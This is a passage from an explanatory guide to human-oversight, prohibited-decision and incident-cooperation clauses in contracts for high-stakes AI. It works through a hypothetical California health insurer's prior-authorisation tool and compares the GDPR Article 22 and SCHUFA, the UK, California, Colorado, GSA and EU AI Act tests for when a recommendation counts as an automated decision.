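# Human oversight, prohibited-decision and incident clauses in contracts for high-stakes AI

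## What these contract clauses do and where they are found

Organisations that use artificial intelligence to help decide who receives insurance cover, a job, a loan, medical treatment or a public benefit often buy the system from another company, as defence ministries do with some of their software. The law limits some of these decisions, but the limits vary by country, by sector and, in the United States, by state. Buyer and seller can go further than the law in the purchase contract by agreeing which decisions the system must not be used for, what a person must do before a decision takes effect, and how each side will help the other when something goes wrong.

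Those three subjects correspond to prohibited-decision clauses, human review clauses and incident cooperation clauses. Lawyers do not use these names uniformly. The same duties may appear under headings such as "acceptable use", "oversight" or "security incidents", and some contracts spread one duty over several documents. Anyone judging a contract therefore has to search for the duty rather than the name.

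### The parties to an AI purchase

A hypothetical health insurer in California requires prior authorisation for many treatments, which means that a doctor must get the insurer's approval before it will agree to pay. The insurer receives 20,000 such requests a month. It buys a tool that recommends approval for 15,000 of them and denial or reduction for the other 5,000. The company that sells the tool built it on another company's AI model.

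The insurer is the customer, the organisation that buys the AI system and uses it in its own work. The supplier sells the system to the customer, and the developer makes the underlying AI model. One company can be both supplier and developer, but in the insurer's case they are separate, and the insurer may have no direct contract with the developer. If the developer changes its model in a way that makes the tool refuse more requests, the insurer relies on the supplier to tell it. Drafters deal with this through a flow-down, which requires the supplier to impose the same terms on its subcontractors and upstream suppliers.

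The patient is the affected person, the one the decision is about. She has an insurance policy, but she is not a party to the contract for the tool and has probably never heard of it. She usually can't enforce that contract's terms, so a clause that protects her depends on the insurer or the supplier having its own reason to enforce it, such as fear of a regulator or a right to compensation.

Real supply chains can be longer. The model's maker, its host and the company that builds it into a finished application can be three separate vendors, according to Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026). The last of them may have to answer for a model that it does not control. In a draft contract clause of June 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for US federal agencies, distinguished four roles: the developer that trains the model, the operator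 that hosts and runs it, the integrator that adapts it to a particular use, and the service provider that delivers the finished product to its users (Crowell & Moring, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, 2026). GSA dropped the four definitions from the final text.

The insurer's supplier is both integrator and service provider. It is worth asking who hosts the system before anyone signs, because the host may be the developer, the supplier or a cloud company that neither has mentioned, and it is likely to hold some of the records an investigator would want after a wrongful denial.

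### Assistive use and automated decisions

The same software can be used to assist a decision or to automate it. In assistive use, the AI gives information or a recommendation and a person makes the decision. An automated decision takes effect without meaningful human involvement, whatever the contract calls it.

Suppose an insurer's tool recommends denying a spinal scan. A clinician employed by the insurer reads the doctor's notes, sees that the patient has already tried the cheaper treatment, and approves the scan. This is assistive use, and it would still be assistive if the clinician had read the notes and agreed with the tool. If an employee instead confirms the day's denials as a batch without opening any of them, the tool's recommendation has become the decision. The two cases differ in how much the person knew, how much time they had, and whether they could realistically have chosen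 a different outcome. A contract that only describes the tool as "decision support" doesn't specify any of these conditions.

The harder cases fall between those two. A reviewer may open every file and still agree with the tool almost every time. The tool may be very accurate, or the reviewer may have automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The insurer can't tell which from the agreement rate alone. Courts and regulators have their own tests for whether a tool is assisting with a decision or making it, and those tests do not always match the contract's wording.

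It also matters whether a decision is adverse, meaning that it refuses, reduces, ends or conditions something the affected person wants. If the insurer lets the 15,000 recommended approvals take effect without human review, it is making automated decisions on a large scale, but not adverse ones, and few patients will object. The 5,000 adverse recommendations include reductions, where the doctor asks for twelve sessions of physiotherapy and the insurer agrees to six. An insurer might well count that as an approval in its own statistics, and a contract that protects patients only against "denials" would not cover the reduction.

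### What each kind of clause does

A prohibited decision is one that the contract forbids the AI system to make or, in stricter versions, even to suggest. The insurer and its supplier could agree that the tool may recommend a denial but never issue one. Or they could agree that it must not recommend denials either, so that it approves what it can and passes the remaining requests to a clinician without comment. The stricter version spares the clinician a ready-made answer, but she would soon learn that a request without a recommendation is one the tool did not approve. Since a single sentence can rarely cover a whole workflow, drafters can attach a decision schedule, an annex that lists each decision and what the AI may do about it. The prohibition can bind both sides, with the supplier promising to build and configure the tool to stay within the limit and the customer promising not to use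 it beyond the limit.

A human review clause aims to secure meaningful human review, which is review by a competent person who has the information, time and authority to change the outcome. A clause that only requires a clinician to "review all adverse recommendations" specifies none of these, so the insurer could comply on paper by having one exhausted clinician sign 5,000 a month. A more useful clause sets out who may review, what they must look at, and what happens when they disagree with the tool. Most of the work falls on the customer, whose staff do the reviewing, but the supplier has to provide a tool that shows clinicians the records behind a recommendation and lets them overrule it.

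An incident cooperation duty is a contractual duty to notify, preserve evidence, explain, correct and assist after an AI system causes or nearly causes harm. It is needed because each party holds only some of the facts. Suppose an insurer's AI tool starts to recommend denials for a group of patients who plainly qualify for treatment. The insurer has the medical files and its reviewers' notes. The supplier knows how it configured the tool that week. The developer may be the only one who knows whether the model changed. None of the three can work out the cause alone, and after an injury each has reasons to keep quiet, since the others are possible opponents in a lawsuit. Routine deletion can also destroy logs before anyone asks for them. Ordinary data-breach clauses are a poor substitute because a wrongful denial may involve no data leak or intruder and so might never trigger the duty to give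 notice.

### Usage policies and negotiated agreements

The insurer may find that some limits already exist before it negotiates anything. A usage policy is a developer's published rules on how customers may use its models, and it binds those customers through the contract. The restrictions typically reach the insurer through its supplier, which accepted the policy to gain access to the model and passes them on in its own terms. Developers write these policies for all their customers and revise them from time to time, and the current version normally applies unless the parties have agreed otherwise. A use that the policy allowed at signature may therefore no longer be allowed a year later. A cautious drafter attaches the version in force at signature and requires notice of any change.

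The customer and supplier shape the negotiated agreement together. It usually consists of a main body of general terms followed by annexes, which are the natural place for details such as the decision schedule, the instructions for reviewers, and the contact points and deadlines for incidents. The main body should also contain an order of precedence, a clause that determines which document prevails when two parts of the contract conflict. Without one, a general sentence elsewhere in the contract can override a carefully written annex.

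How much the customer can negotiate depends on what it is buying. *Contract clauses*, a guide from the public procurement non-profit Open Contracting Partnership, says that a buyer of an off-the-shelf product can compare the vendor's standard licence terms with its own requirements and see where the terms fall short, while a buyer of a customised or built-to-order system can put its requirements into the contract. The insurer's tool is probably a standard product that the supplier adjusts to the insurer's coverage rules, so the insurer should expect to accept much of the standard text and push for an annex of its own.

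The Open Contracting Partnership also advises buyers to keep contracts short and clear, and warns that even the most stringent contract can fail to prevent problems. Unrealistic demands about transparency or accuracy can prolong a negotiation or end it. Keeping contracts short is in tension with the need for a detailed decision schedule. One way to do both is to limit the binding clause to a few lines and put the schedule in an annex that the people who run the workflow can read without a lawyer.

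### The European model clauses

Public buyers have produced much of the ready-made wording. The European Union's version comes from the Community of Practice on Public Procurement of AI, a group of stakeholders who meet to share what they have learned about buying AI. The group published its first text on 29 September 2023. According to the European Commission's *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses*, the group later replaced it with a version dated 5 March 2025 that follows the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI.

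It contains two templates, which the law firm Covington describes on its blog Inside Privacy. One is for systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk and draws on the duties in Chapter III of the Act. The other is lighter and is for systems outside that class that may still pose risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. Buyers can also use the lighter template for algorithmic systems that fall outside the Act's definition of AI, which helps when a vendor insists that its product is only a set of rules. A commentary explains how to choose and adapt the provisions.

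The templates are not law, and the Commission has not officially endorsed them, although according to the commentary it "supported" the group that wrote them. Like any other contract term, they bind a supplier only once the buyer has put them into a contract and the supplier has signed it. The AI Act applies in stages, so a supplier could owe a duty to its customer by contract before it owes the same duty to a regulator. The group wrote the templates for public organisations but suggests in the commentary that private companies may find some clauses useful as a reference. The Californian insurer could borrow wording from them if it checked each clause for reliance on EU definitions that have no meaning in its own contract.

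### The US federal clause

The American counterpart, GSA's clause 552.239-7001, has a stronger status. It has been in force since 19 October 2026 and covers large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI model that generates text. The clause went through three versions, which Crowell & Moring and Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule on Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) compare in detail. All three have the same number, so a drafter who finds "552.239-7001" in an old contract or a law firm's newsletter needs to check which version it refers to.

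| | First draft, March 2026 | Second draft, 17 June 2026 | Final text, 28 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title | Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems | Basic Safeguarding of Data within Large Language Model Artificial Intelligence Systems | Same as June |
| Scope | Contracts for "AI capabilities", a term GSA left undefined | LLMs that process government data, with exceptions for common commercial products and incidental use | Purchases where the LLM is a "material feature" and government data goes directly into it or comes out of it |
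| Companies further up the chain | Contractor answers for any "service provider" | Four roles, each with its own companion clause | Subcontractors that handle government data while designing, developing, deploying, operating or monitoring the AI |
| Foreign systems | American AI systems only | Contractor must maximise use of US systems | Contractor must maximise use of US systems |
| Status | Draft | Draft for public comment | In force |

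Sources differ on the date of the first draft. The draft itself, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), is dated February 2026. The law firm Wiley, in *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026), places its release in January, and most accounts give March. They all appear to refer to the same text.

GSA received more than 75 comments over the summer, many of them critical, and narrowed the clause in response. It issued the result as a class deviation, a departure from its own acquisition regulation that contracting officers can apply without waiting for a formal change to the rules. According to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, the policy lasts until GSA rescinds it or codifies it through formal rulemaking, with another round of public comment. The clause applies to new GSA solicitations issued on or after 19 October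 and to the resulting contracts. Contracting officers may also add it to existing contracts, according to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*. GSA planned to add it to the Multiple Award Schedule, its large catalogue of standing contracts, through an update that Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) dates to 6 November. On 17 November, Legal 500's *GSA Finalizes New AI Contract Clause* (2026) still described the formal rulemaking as a separate process, so the wording could change again.

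The clause mainly protects government data, as its title suggests. It contains rules on data storage, ownership and foreign control, along with a provision on human oversight and duties to report certain incidents. It has no list of prohibited decisions of the kind a health insurer would need. Where it applies, it overrides conflicting terms in the contractor's own commercial agreements, which no voluntary template can do by itself.

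The clause does not bind the hypothetical insurer, a private company that buys nothing through GSA, but it may help the insurer negotiate. If the supplier also sells an LLM product to federal agencies, it may already have accepted duties of oversight, notice and flow-down there, and would find it harder to claim that such duties are impossible.

### Other templates

The Open Contracting Partnership's list of resources includes three more sets of wording. The Australian government's AI model clauses are a second public-sector model, alongside the European one. The GovAI Coalition, a group made up largely of US state and local government bodies, offers a template vendor agreement, which is a good starting point for a city or county that doesn't have a large legal department. The Society for Computers and Law, a British association for technology law, has published Artificial Intelligence Contractual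 Clauses. A private company such as the insurer may find these easier to adapt because they were written by a professional association rather than a public buyer. All three are templates and bind no one until the parties adopt them. The contract should include the chosen wording in full rather than link to it, because the publisher can change the linked page.

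## When a recommendation counts as a decision in law

Whichever template the parties start from, a court or regulator will judge whether the tool makes decisions by looking at what happened to the affected person and what the customer's staff did beforehand, not by the parties' label for the tool alone. The label is some evidence of what the parties intended, but weak evidence if the staff worked differently.

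Laws mainly distinguish assistance from automated decisions either by how much the software's output influenced the result or by what the human reviewer knew and did. The same workflow can therefore count as assistance in one place and as an automated decision in another, which is awkward for a customer that operates in both and wants one definition in its contract.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22(1) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, applies to a decision about a person if it is based solely on automated processing and has legal effects for that person or affects them in a similarly significant way. Automated processing includes profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person, such as their health or their ability to repay a loan.

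Article 22(1) of the GDPR is worded as a right not to be subject to certain automated decisions, but the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) treats it as a prohibition in principle, according to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions*. An organisation can therefore break it even if nobody has claimed the right or complained.

An organisation may automate a significant decision only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. If it relies on contract or consent, it must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the result. To use health data or other sensitive data in such a decision, it needs explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

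Most arguments about Article 22 concern the word "solely", which gives organisations an incentive to avoid the article by placing a person somewhere in the process. In guidelines revised in 2018, European data protection authorities said that a company cannot escape the article by inventing human involvement, and that the person involved needs the authority and competence to change the decision. That guidance deals with a token reviewer inside one organisation. A court case later settled what happens when one company produces the score and another makes the formal decision.

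### The SCHUFA judgment

SCHUFA is a German credit agency that sells scores estimating how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank refused a loan to an applicant, known in the proceedings as OQ, after SCHUFA had supplied a poor score. When OQ asked for an explanation, SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the data it had used and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

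AI suppliers make much the same argument when their terms state that the customer is solely responsible for all decisions. OQ complained to Hesse's data protection authority, which declined to act, and then went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the CJEU whether calculating the score was already an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, as quoted in GRC World Forums' *This EU Court Case Could Expand the GDPR's 'Automated Decision-Making' Rules*. The CJEU answered yes in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as SCHUFA.

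The GDPR does not define "decision", and the Court read the word broadly enough to include the calculation of a score. The calculation was entirely automatic and a form of profiling. It also significantly affected the applicant, because the Wiesbaden court had found that an insufficient score led the bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases". All the conditions of Article 22(1) were therefore met when SCHUFA produced the score, before the bank decided on the loan.

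The Court supported this with an argument about gaps in protection, which Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes. If the score were only a preparatory act, and only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, Article 22 would not apply to the agency. TLT's *SCHUFA case CJEU rules on scope of Article 22* sets out the result: the agency would have no duty to explain the logic of its scoring to the applicant, and the bank didn't know the logic and so couldn't explain it.

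How far the judgment reaches is less clear. The Court did not say what share of cases "almost all" means, or what a loan officer would have to do for a refusal not to be treated as the result of the score. It inferred strong reliance from outcomes. An agreement rate alone can't show whether anyone checked, but the inference was fairly safe in SCHUFA's case because the bank could not see how the agency had arrived at the score and so had little means of checking it. A clinician with the full medical record is better able to check a tool's recommendation, and an insurer could reasonably argue that her agreement with it is her own judgement, though that argument would fail if she never opened the record.

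The judgment also placed Article 22 duties on the credit agency, SCHUFA, and not only on the lender, as Ruth Boardman of the law firm Bird & Bird stresses in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*. SCHUFA was a controller, meaning that it decided for itself why and how to process the data, and it sold scores to banks that were also controllers. A supplier that runs a tool on a customer's files, following the customer's instructions, is more likely to be a processor, in which case the Article 22 duty would normally remain with the customer. A supplier that pools data from many insurers and sells them a ready-made score for each patient would look much more like SCHUFA. The contract should record which arrangement the parties have, and they have to handle the data that way in practice.

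The law firm Michalsons notes that the Court returned the case to the Wiesbaden court to decide whether a German exemption for credit scoring was valid. The interpretation of Article 22 itself is settled.

### The proposal to change Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. The dispute is mainly about the contract exception, which currently requires an automated decision to be necessary for the contract. Itxaso Domínguez de Olazábal of the campaign group European Digital Rights (EDRi) argues in *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance* (2026) that the proposal would weaken this requirement. If necessity depends on how a company designs its service, she writes, automation can become lawful simply because the business model relies on it.

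National governments seem to have had little interest in the change. Their first compromise text appeared to drop it, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). A June 2026 presidency note, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), lists the GDPR amendments in a later draft, and none concerns Article 22. The Council, which represents the governments, agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Two reports on that position, Lexie White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* for the privacy association IAPP and the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* (2026), mention no change to Article 22.

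Negotiations between the institutions cannot begin until the European Parliament has agreed its position. Article 22 therefore still applies as the Court interpreted it in 2023, and the Commission's wording could in principle return during the talks. A contract lasting several years should refer to the article as amended from time to time.

### The UK test

The UK kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU and has since amended it. The SCHUFA judgment came too late to bind British courts, but they may take it into account. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with new articles. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision", and significant if it has a legal or similarly significant effect on the person. Most of the Act's main data protection provisions were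 in force by February 2026, according to a guide to the Act by nibusinessinfo, a Northern Ireland business advice service.

The phrase "in the taking of the decision" determines when the person must be involved. A clinician who looks at a request only after the patient appeals was not involved in taking the original decision, however thorough she is on appeal. *Humans in the lead* (2026), a guide by the London Office of Technology and Innovation (LOTI) and the law firm Shoosmiths, explains that human review therefore has two separate legal roles in the UK. It helps determine whether a decision is solely automated, and organisations must offer it under data protection law. A contract that promises "human review" without saying when it takes place could cover only the second role.

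The Act does not define "meaningful", but it requires anyone applying the test to consider how far profiling produced the decision, a requirement that the law firm DAC Beachcroft highlights for health organisations. This brings the UK closer to the European concern with reliance, though heavy use of profiling is only one factor. LOTI's guide adds that review must be timely, competent and more than a token gesture. Ministers may also make regulations on the meaning of "meaningful", and the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK regulator, planned updated guidance for spring 2026, according to Kennedys' *The UK DUA Act's Reform Pillars*. Parties that copy the statutory phrase into a contract should say whether any later official definition will apply to it.

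For most data, the consequences of failing the test are milder in the UK than in the EU. Organisations may now take solely automated decisions on a wider range of legal grounds, provided they inform the person and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The National Law Review reports that the stricter rules still apply to sensitive data, which includes health data. A British health insurer would therefore gain little from the change.

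### California's three-part test

California offers the most concrete definition of human involvement, in regulations under the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), the state's general privacy law. According to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology (ADMT)*, the agency's board adopted the rules on 24 July 2025 and the state approved them on 22 September. The rules took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the part on automated decision-making technology (ADMT).

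Technology counts as ADMT if it processes personal information and replaces human decision-making or "substantially" replaces it. Substantial replacement means that the business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. Faegre Drinker (2025) quotes the three things that the reviewer must do or have for human involvement to exist:

- She must know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision.
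- She must review and analyse the output, together with any other information relevant to making or changing the decision.
- She must have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

All three conditions are necessary. A senior doctor with full authority who reads only the tool's one-line recommendation does not meet the analysis condition, and a nurse who studies every page but needs a manager's permission to approve does not meet the authority condition. The definition sets no minimum time per case, but time matters indirectly because nobody can analyse a long medical record in thirty seconds.

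The agency narrowed the definition in May 2025 after widespread criticism of an earlier draft, leaving a fairly high threshold. A business whose reviewers meet all three conditions is outside the ADMT rules even if they nearly always agree with the software. Any other business must notify people before using the technology, tell them on request how it reached the result, and let them either opt out or appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. There are exceptions, including one for certain hiring and admissions tools.

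The rules may cover the hypothetical insurer's recruitment software but not its prior-authorisation tool. *A view from DC* (Cobun Zweifel-Keegan, IAPP, 2026) lists the decisions they cover: financial and lending services, housing, education, employment and healthcare services. Insurance is not on the list, though prior authorisation might count as a decision about healthcare services. More importantly, the CCPA exempts medical information that federal or state health privacy law already protects, and most of a prior-authorisation file is information of this kind. The insurer's lawyers can still use the three-part definition in the contract, because it describes conduct that somebody can check.

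### Colorado's replacement law

Colorado passed the first comprehensive state AI law in the United States in 2024, and older contracts and guides still refer to it, but the state repealed it before it took effect. The governor signed its replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, on 14 May 2026, and the new law's main duties apply to decisions made from 1 January 2027 (Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026)).

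Colorado's new law covers technology used to "make, guide, or assist" a decision about someone in a listed field, including insurance and healthcare services. The output must "materially influence" the decision, meaning it must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome. According to the National Law Review's *Colorado's New AI Act Targets Automated Decision-Making for Consequential Decisions* (2026), ranking, scoring and recommending can all qualify. Human involvement does not exempt a tool, so an insurer whose clinicians read every page and carefully consider every request would still be using covered technology if the recommendation affected their decisions.

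Colorado's law excludes software used solely to summarise, organise, translate, draft, route or present information for human review, according to the National Law Review's *Colorado's AI Law Gets Major Rewrite* (2026). It also excludes general-purpose language models, but only if nobody has configured or marketed them for the decisions it covers and the developer's usage policy prohibits such use. The list of sensitive decisions in a developer's usage policy can therefore affect whether the law covers its model.

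In Colorado, human review is a remedy for an adverse outcome. The customer has 30 days after the outcome to explain in plain language the decision and the technology's part in it. The affected person can then ask to have inaccurate data corrected and the decision reconsidered by a trained person who has authority to override the system and does not defer to its output. The customer owes this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", a phrase likely to cause disputes. The law also requires the maker of a covered system to explain its intended uses, its known limitations and how to review its output, which gives a customer a legal reason to request the same information in the contract. Only the state attorney general can enforce these duties, with fines of up to $20,000 per violation, according to the National Law Review's *Colorado's SB 26-189* (2026).

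The details were still changing in late 2026. On 6 October, the attorney general issued interim rules that would further define what makes a review meaningful, including the reviewer's training, and took comments until 26 October. A federal court has also barred the attorney general from starting enforcement for a specified period, at the joint request of the parties to a lawsuit. The order affects when a breach could bring a penalty, but the law's compliance date remains 1 January 2027.

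### The tests side by side

| Law | Trigger | What the person must do | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: GDPR Article 22, after SCHUFA | Automated processing alone produces a decision with legal or similarly significant effects. A score can be that decision if its recipient draws strongly on it | No list in the article. Official guidance requires authority and competence to change the decision | Unlawful unless necessary for a contract, authorised by law or explicitly agreed to. Tighter limits for health data |
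| UK: Article 22A | No meaningful human involvement in taking a significant decision | Take a meaningful part before the decision. The extent of profiling counts in the assessment | Lawful on more grounds than in the EU, with a right to human intervention and to contest. Strict limits remain for health data |
| California: ADMT rules, from 1 January 2027 | Output replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in a listed field | Understand the output, analyse it with other relevant information, and have authority to change the result | Advance notice, access to an explanation, and either an opt-out or a human appeal |
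| Colorado: SB 26-189, from 1 January 2027 | Output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome in a listed field | Nothing that removes the tool from the law. On request after an adverse outcome, reconsider without deferring to the output | Notice, explanation within 30 days, correction of data, and human review where commercially reasonable |

A customer could adopt California's definition in its contract, comply with it, and still owe notices in Colorado or face a dispute in the EU over whether its staff drew too strongly on the score. It is safer for the contract to define assistive use by what the reviewer does and to list separately the notices and appeals each jurisdiction requires. A definition based on what "the law" treats as assistive would be ambiguous, because jurisdictions differ.

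### Medical decisions reserved for people

Some legislatures have avoided questions of degree by naming a decision that software may not make. California did this for health insurance in Senate Bill 1120, which has applied since 1 January 2025. The law covers insurers that use AI, an algorithm or other software, directly or through another company, in deciding whether a treatment is medically necessary. The tool may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent in the clinical issue, must make that decision after considering the requesting doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances.

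The word "modify" in the law covers the hypothetical insurer's cut of a physiotherapy request from twelve sessions to six. "Delay" could cover a tool that never refuses a request but sends some to a much slower queue. The law also requires a tool that assists with these decisions to use the patient's own clinical information, and it prohibits the tool from basing its determination solely on data about a group. A recommendation based only on what patients with the same diagnosis usually need is therefore not enough.

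One sentence of SB 1120 makes it unclear whether software may approve requests without a clinician. It reserves the determination of medical necessity for a licensed professional, which, read alone, would include a favourable determination. But the sentence refers back to an older provision on denials and modifications, and the prohibition on the tool mentions only denying, delaying and modifying. The better reading is that software may approve. An insurer that plans to approve 15,000 requests a month this way should still confirm this with its regulator, because the business case for the tool probably depends on it.

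The federal government has imposed similar limits on Medicare Advantage plans. These are private health plans that it pays to cover people on Medicare, its insurance programme mainly for those aged 65 and over. Under a 2023 rule of the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), a plan must base decisions about medical necessity on the patient's medical history, the physician's recommendations and the clinical notes. A physician or other professional with expertise in the relevant field must review a full or partial denial before the plan issues it.

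In February 2024, CMS explained that a Medicare Advantage plan may use an algorithm to assist with coverage decisions, but breaks the medical necessity rules if the algorithm decides on the basis of a larger dataset instead of the patient's own circumstances. For example, software may predict how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital, but that prediction alone cannot justify ending the patient's coverage. CMS later proposed specific safeguards for AI in these plans but left them out of the final rule it published in April 2025. Medicare Advantage insurers are therefore still subject to the general rules about medical necessity, whatever tool produced the estimate.

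California's Assembly Bill 1979, from 2026, also bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can't Fire You in California Without a Human*. If a health group owns both a hospital and an insurer, its contract for a shared AI tool would have to comply with this law as well as SB 1120.

### Dismissal and discipline at work

On 30 September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed Senate Bill 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act". It bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. They may rely primarily on one if a human reviewer corroborates the output, using the information behind it or other evidence such as personnel records or witness interviews. CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks* summarises the law less precisely, as a ban on relying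 on AI to decide to fire someone.

If the reviewer cannot corroborate the output, the employer may not use it. The National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives the example of software that reads timecards and reports an employee as chronically absent. The reviewer checks the file and finds that the employee was on protected leave, so the output can't support a dismissal. The reviewer's signature isn't enough without independent support for the conclusion. California's privacy rules are less strict, because they require the reviewer to analyse the output but not to find independent support for it.

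The employer must also tell the employee in writing that it relied primarily on the system and that a person corroborated the result. An employer may be tempted to avoid this notice by claiming that the output was only one of several factors. The law leaves plenty of room for such claims, and the obvious evidence against them would be a record of what the reviewer consulted.

SB 947 is narrower than the bill that Newsom vetoed in October 2025, which would have covered hiring, promotion and other employment decisions. He objected that the earlier bill imposed "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses using even harmless tools, as Grace Elletson reported in *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions* (2025), and noted that the privacy agency's forthcoming rules covered some of the same ground. Because SB 947 covers discipline and dismissal, an employer that rejects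 job applicants by algorithm must look to the ADMT rules and discrimination law.

The law appears to take effect on 1 July 2027, the date given in TechRadar's *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) and the National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026). The National Law Review article with the timecard example gives 1 January 2027, possibly through confusion with a companion law on layoffs that begins that day.

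The insurer could come under SB 947 through its own prior-authorisation tool. The tool records how many cases each clinician handles and how often she overrules it. If the insurer fed those records into software that scores staff performance, and then disciplined a clinician with a low score, it would need a person to corroborate the score from other evidence. Its clinicians would also have a strong reason to agree with the tool, which would undermine the insurer's claim that they are free to decide.

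### Two people for biometric identification

Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act covers remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera against a database. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Two officers who look at one screen together and agree on a match have probably not verified it separately.

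EU or national lawmakers can waive the two-person check for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if they consider it disproportionate. A false match in these settings can lead to arrest or detention, so the safeguard may be missing where an affected person would most want it. A police force or border agency that buys such a system could still promise two-person verification in its contract or internal rules, since the exception doesn't forbid it.

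Article 14(5) can also create product requirements, because the provider may either build the oversight measures into the system or specify them for the user to carry out. A buyer should therefore ask for separate logins and a screen that hides the first person's answer from the second. Specifying these before purchase is much cheaper than adding them later.

### When the EU high-risk duties begin

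Article 14 belongs to the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The EU has postponed them. The dates depend on the kind of system, as Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus On AI* (2026) explained while the negotiations were under way:

- From 2 December 2027, the duties apply to stand-alone systems for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act. The list includes recruitment, credit scoring, access to public benefits and biometric identification.
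- From 2 August 2028, they apply to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, as listed in Annex I. Medical devices are an example.

Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* describes a compromise text that justified the delay on the grounds that technical standards, official guidance and national authorities were late. The EU adopted the AI part of the Omnibus on 29 June 2026, and it entered into force in July. The separate GDPR part is still under negotiation, so a drafter who reads that "the Digital Omnibus" has passed should check which part the writer means.

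The postponement covers the high-risk duties on human oversight and the serious-incident reporting attached to them. It does not affect Article 22 of the GDPR, which already applies. A European bank that buys a credit-scoring tool in 2027 may have no oversight duty under the AI Act until December, yet breach the GDPR on the first day. In the meantime, the European model clauses can fill the gap by contract.

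A private insurer's prior-authorisation tool is not clearly on the Annex III list, because the entry on health insurance concerns risk assessment and pricing, while prior authorisation concerns payment for a particular treatment. If a public body used a similar tool to decide who may receive healthcare services, the entry on public benefits and services would probably apply.

### Which of the insurer's uses stay assistive

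The insurer's safest use of the tool is to have it find the relevant pages in a patient's record and list the treatments she has already tried, leaving a clinician to decide without a recommendation from it. This use is assistive under every test above, and Colorado's exclusion covers tools that do only this. The insurer would lose the exclusion if the tool also scored the request. It would also have a problem if clinicians stopped reading the records and relied on the tool's summary, because a summary that omits a failed course of physiotherapy can determine the outcome before the clinician sees the case.

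On the better reading of SB 1120, the insurer may let the 15,000 monthly approvals in California take effect without a clinician's review. An insurer with patients in the EU could not assume this is allowed, because Article 22 is not limited to adverse decisions, and approving expensive treatment arguably has a significant effect on the patient. If Article 22 applied, the insurer would need explicit consent or a suitable law, because the data concern health. A regulator could object to the lack of a legal basis even if no patient did.

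The 5,000 recommendations to deny or reduce are the hard cases. Suppose clinicians uphold 4,900 of them, or 98 percent. A European court might regard this as refusal in almost all cases and ask whether the insurer drew strongly on the tool. In the UK, the 98 percent rate would raise questions about what the clinicians did. Under California's three-part definition, the rate alone would prove nothing, and the insurer would have to show that the clinicians had analysed the files. In Colorado, the rate would hardly matter, because a recommendation that affects the outcome is enough. SB 1120 would require the insurer to show that a qualified professional made each determination after considering the patient's own circumstances.

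Forbidding the tool to recommend denials would help, but clinicians would still know which requests it had not approved. If they refused nearly all of those, an affected person could argue that the tool's failure to approve works like a low credit score. Also sending clinicians some requests that the tool would have approved would make non-approval a less reliable signal and give them a reason to examine each request.

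Several ordinary management choices could turn the insurer's assistive use into automated decisions without any change to the software or the contract:

- Staffing may be too thin for real review. One clinician handling all 5,000 adverse recommendations in a 160-hour month would have less than two minutes for each.
- The system may let her confirm denials in batches or hide the medical record behind several extra clicks.
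- She may need a manager's approval to overrule the tool but not to agree with it.
- The system may issue the recommended denial automatically when a deadline expires and nobody has acted.

The automatic denial is the clearest breach of SB 1120, because the software alone refuses the care. Insurers can easily miss it when buying a tool, since suppliers can present it as a feature that helps them meet deadlines. The insurer should ask what the tool does with a request that nobody has handled, and have the supplier disable any default that refuses or reduces care.

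## Listing the decisions the AI may make, may inform and must stay out of

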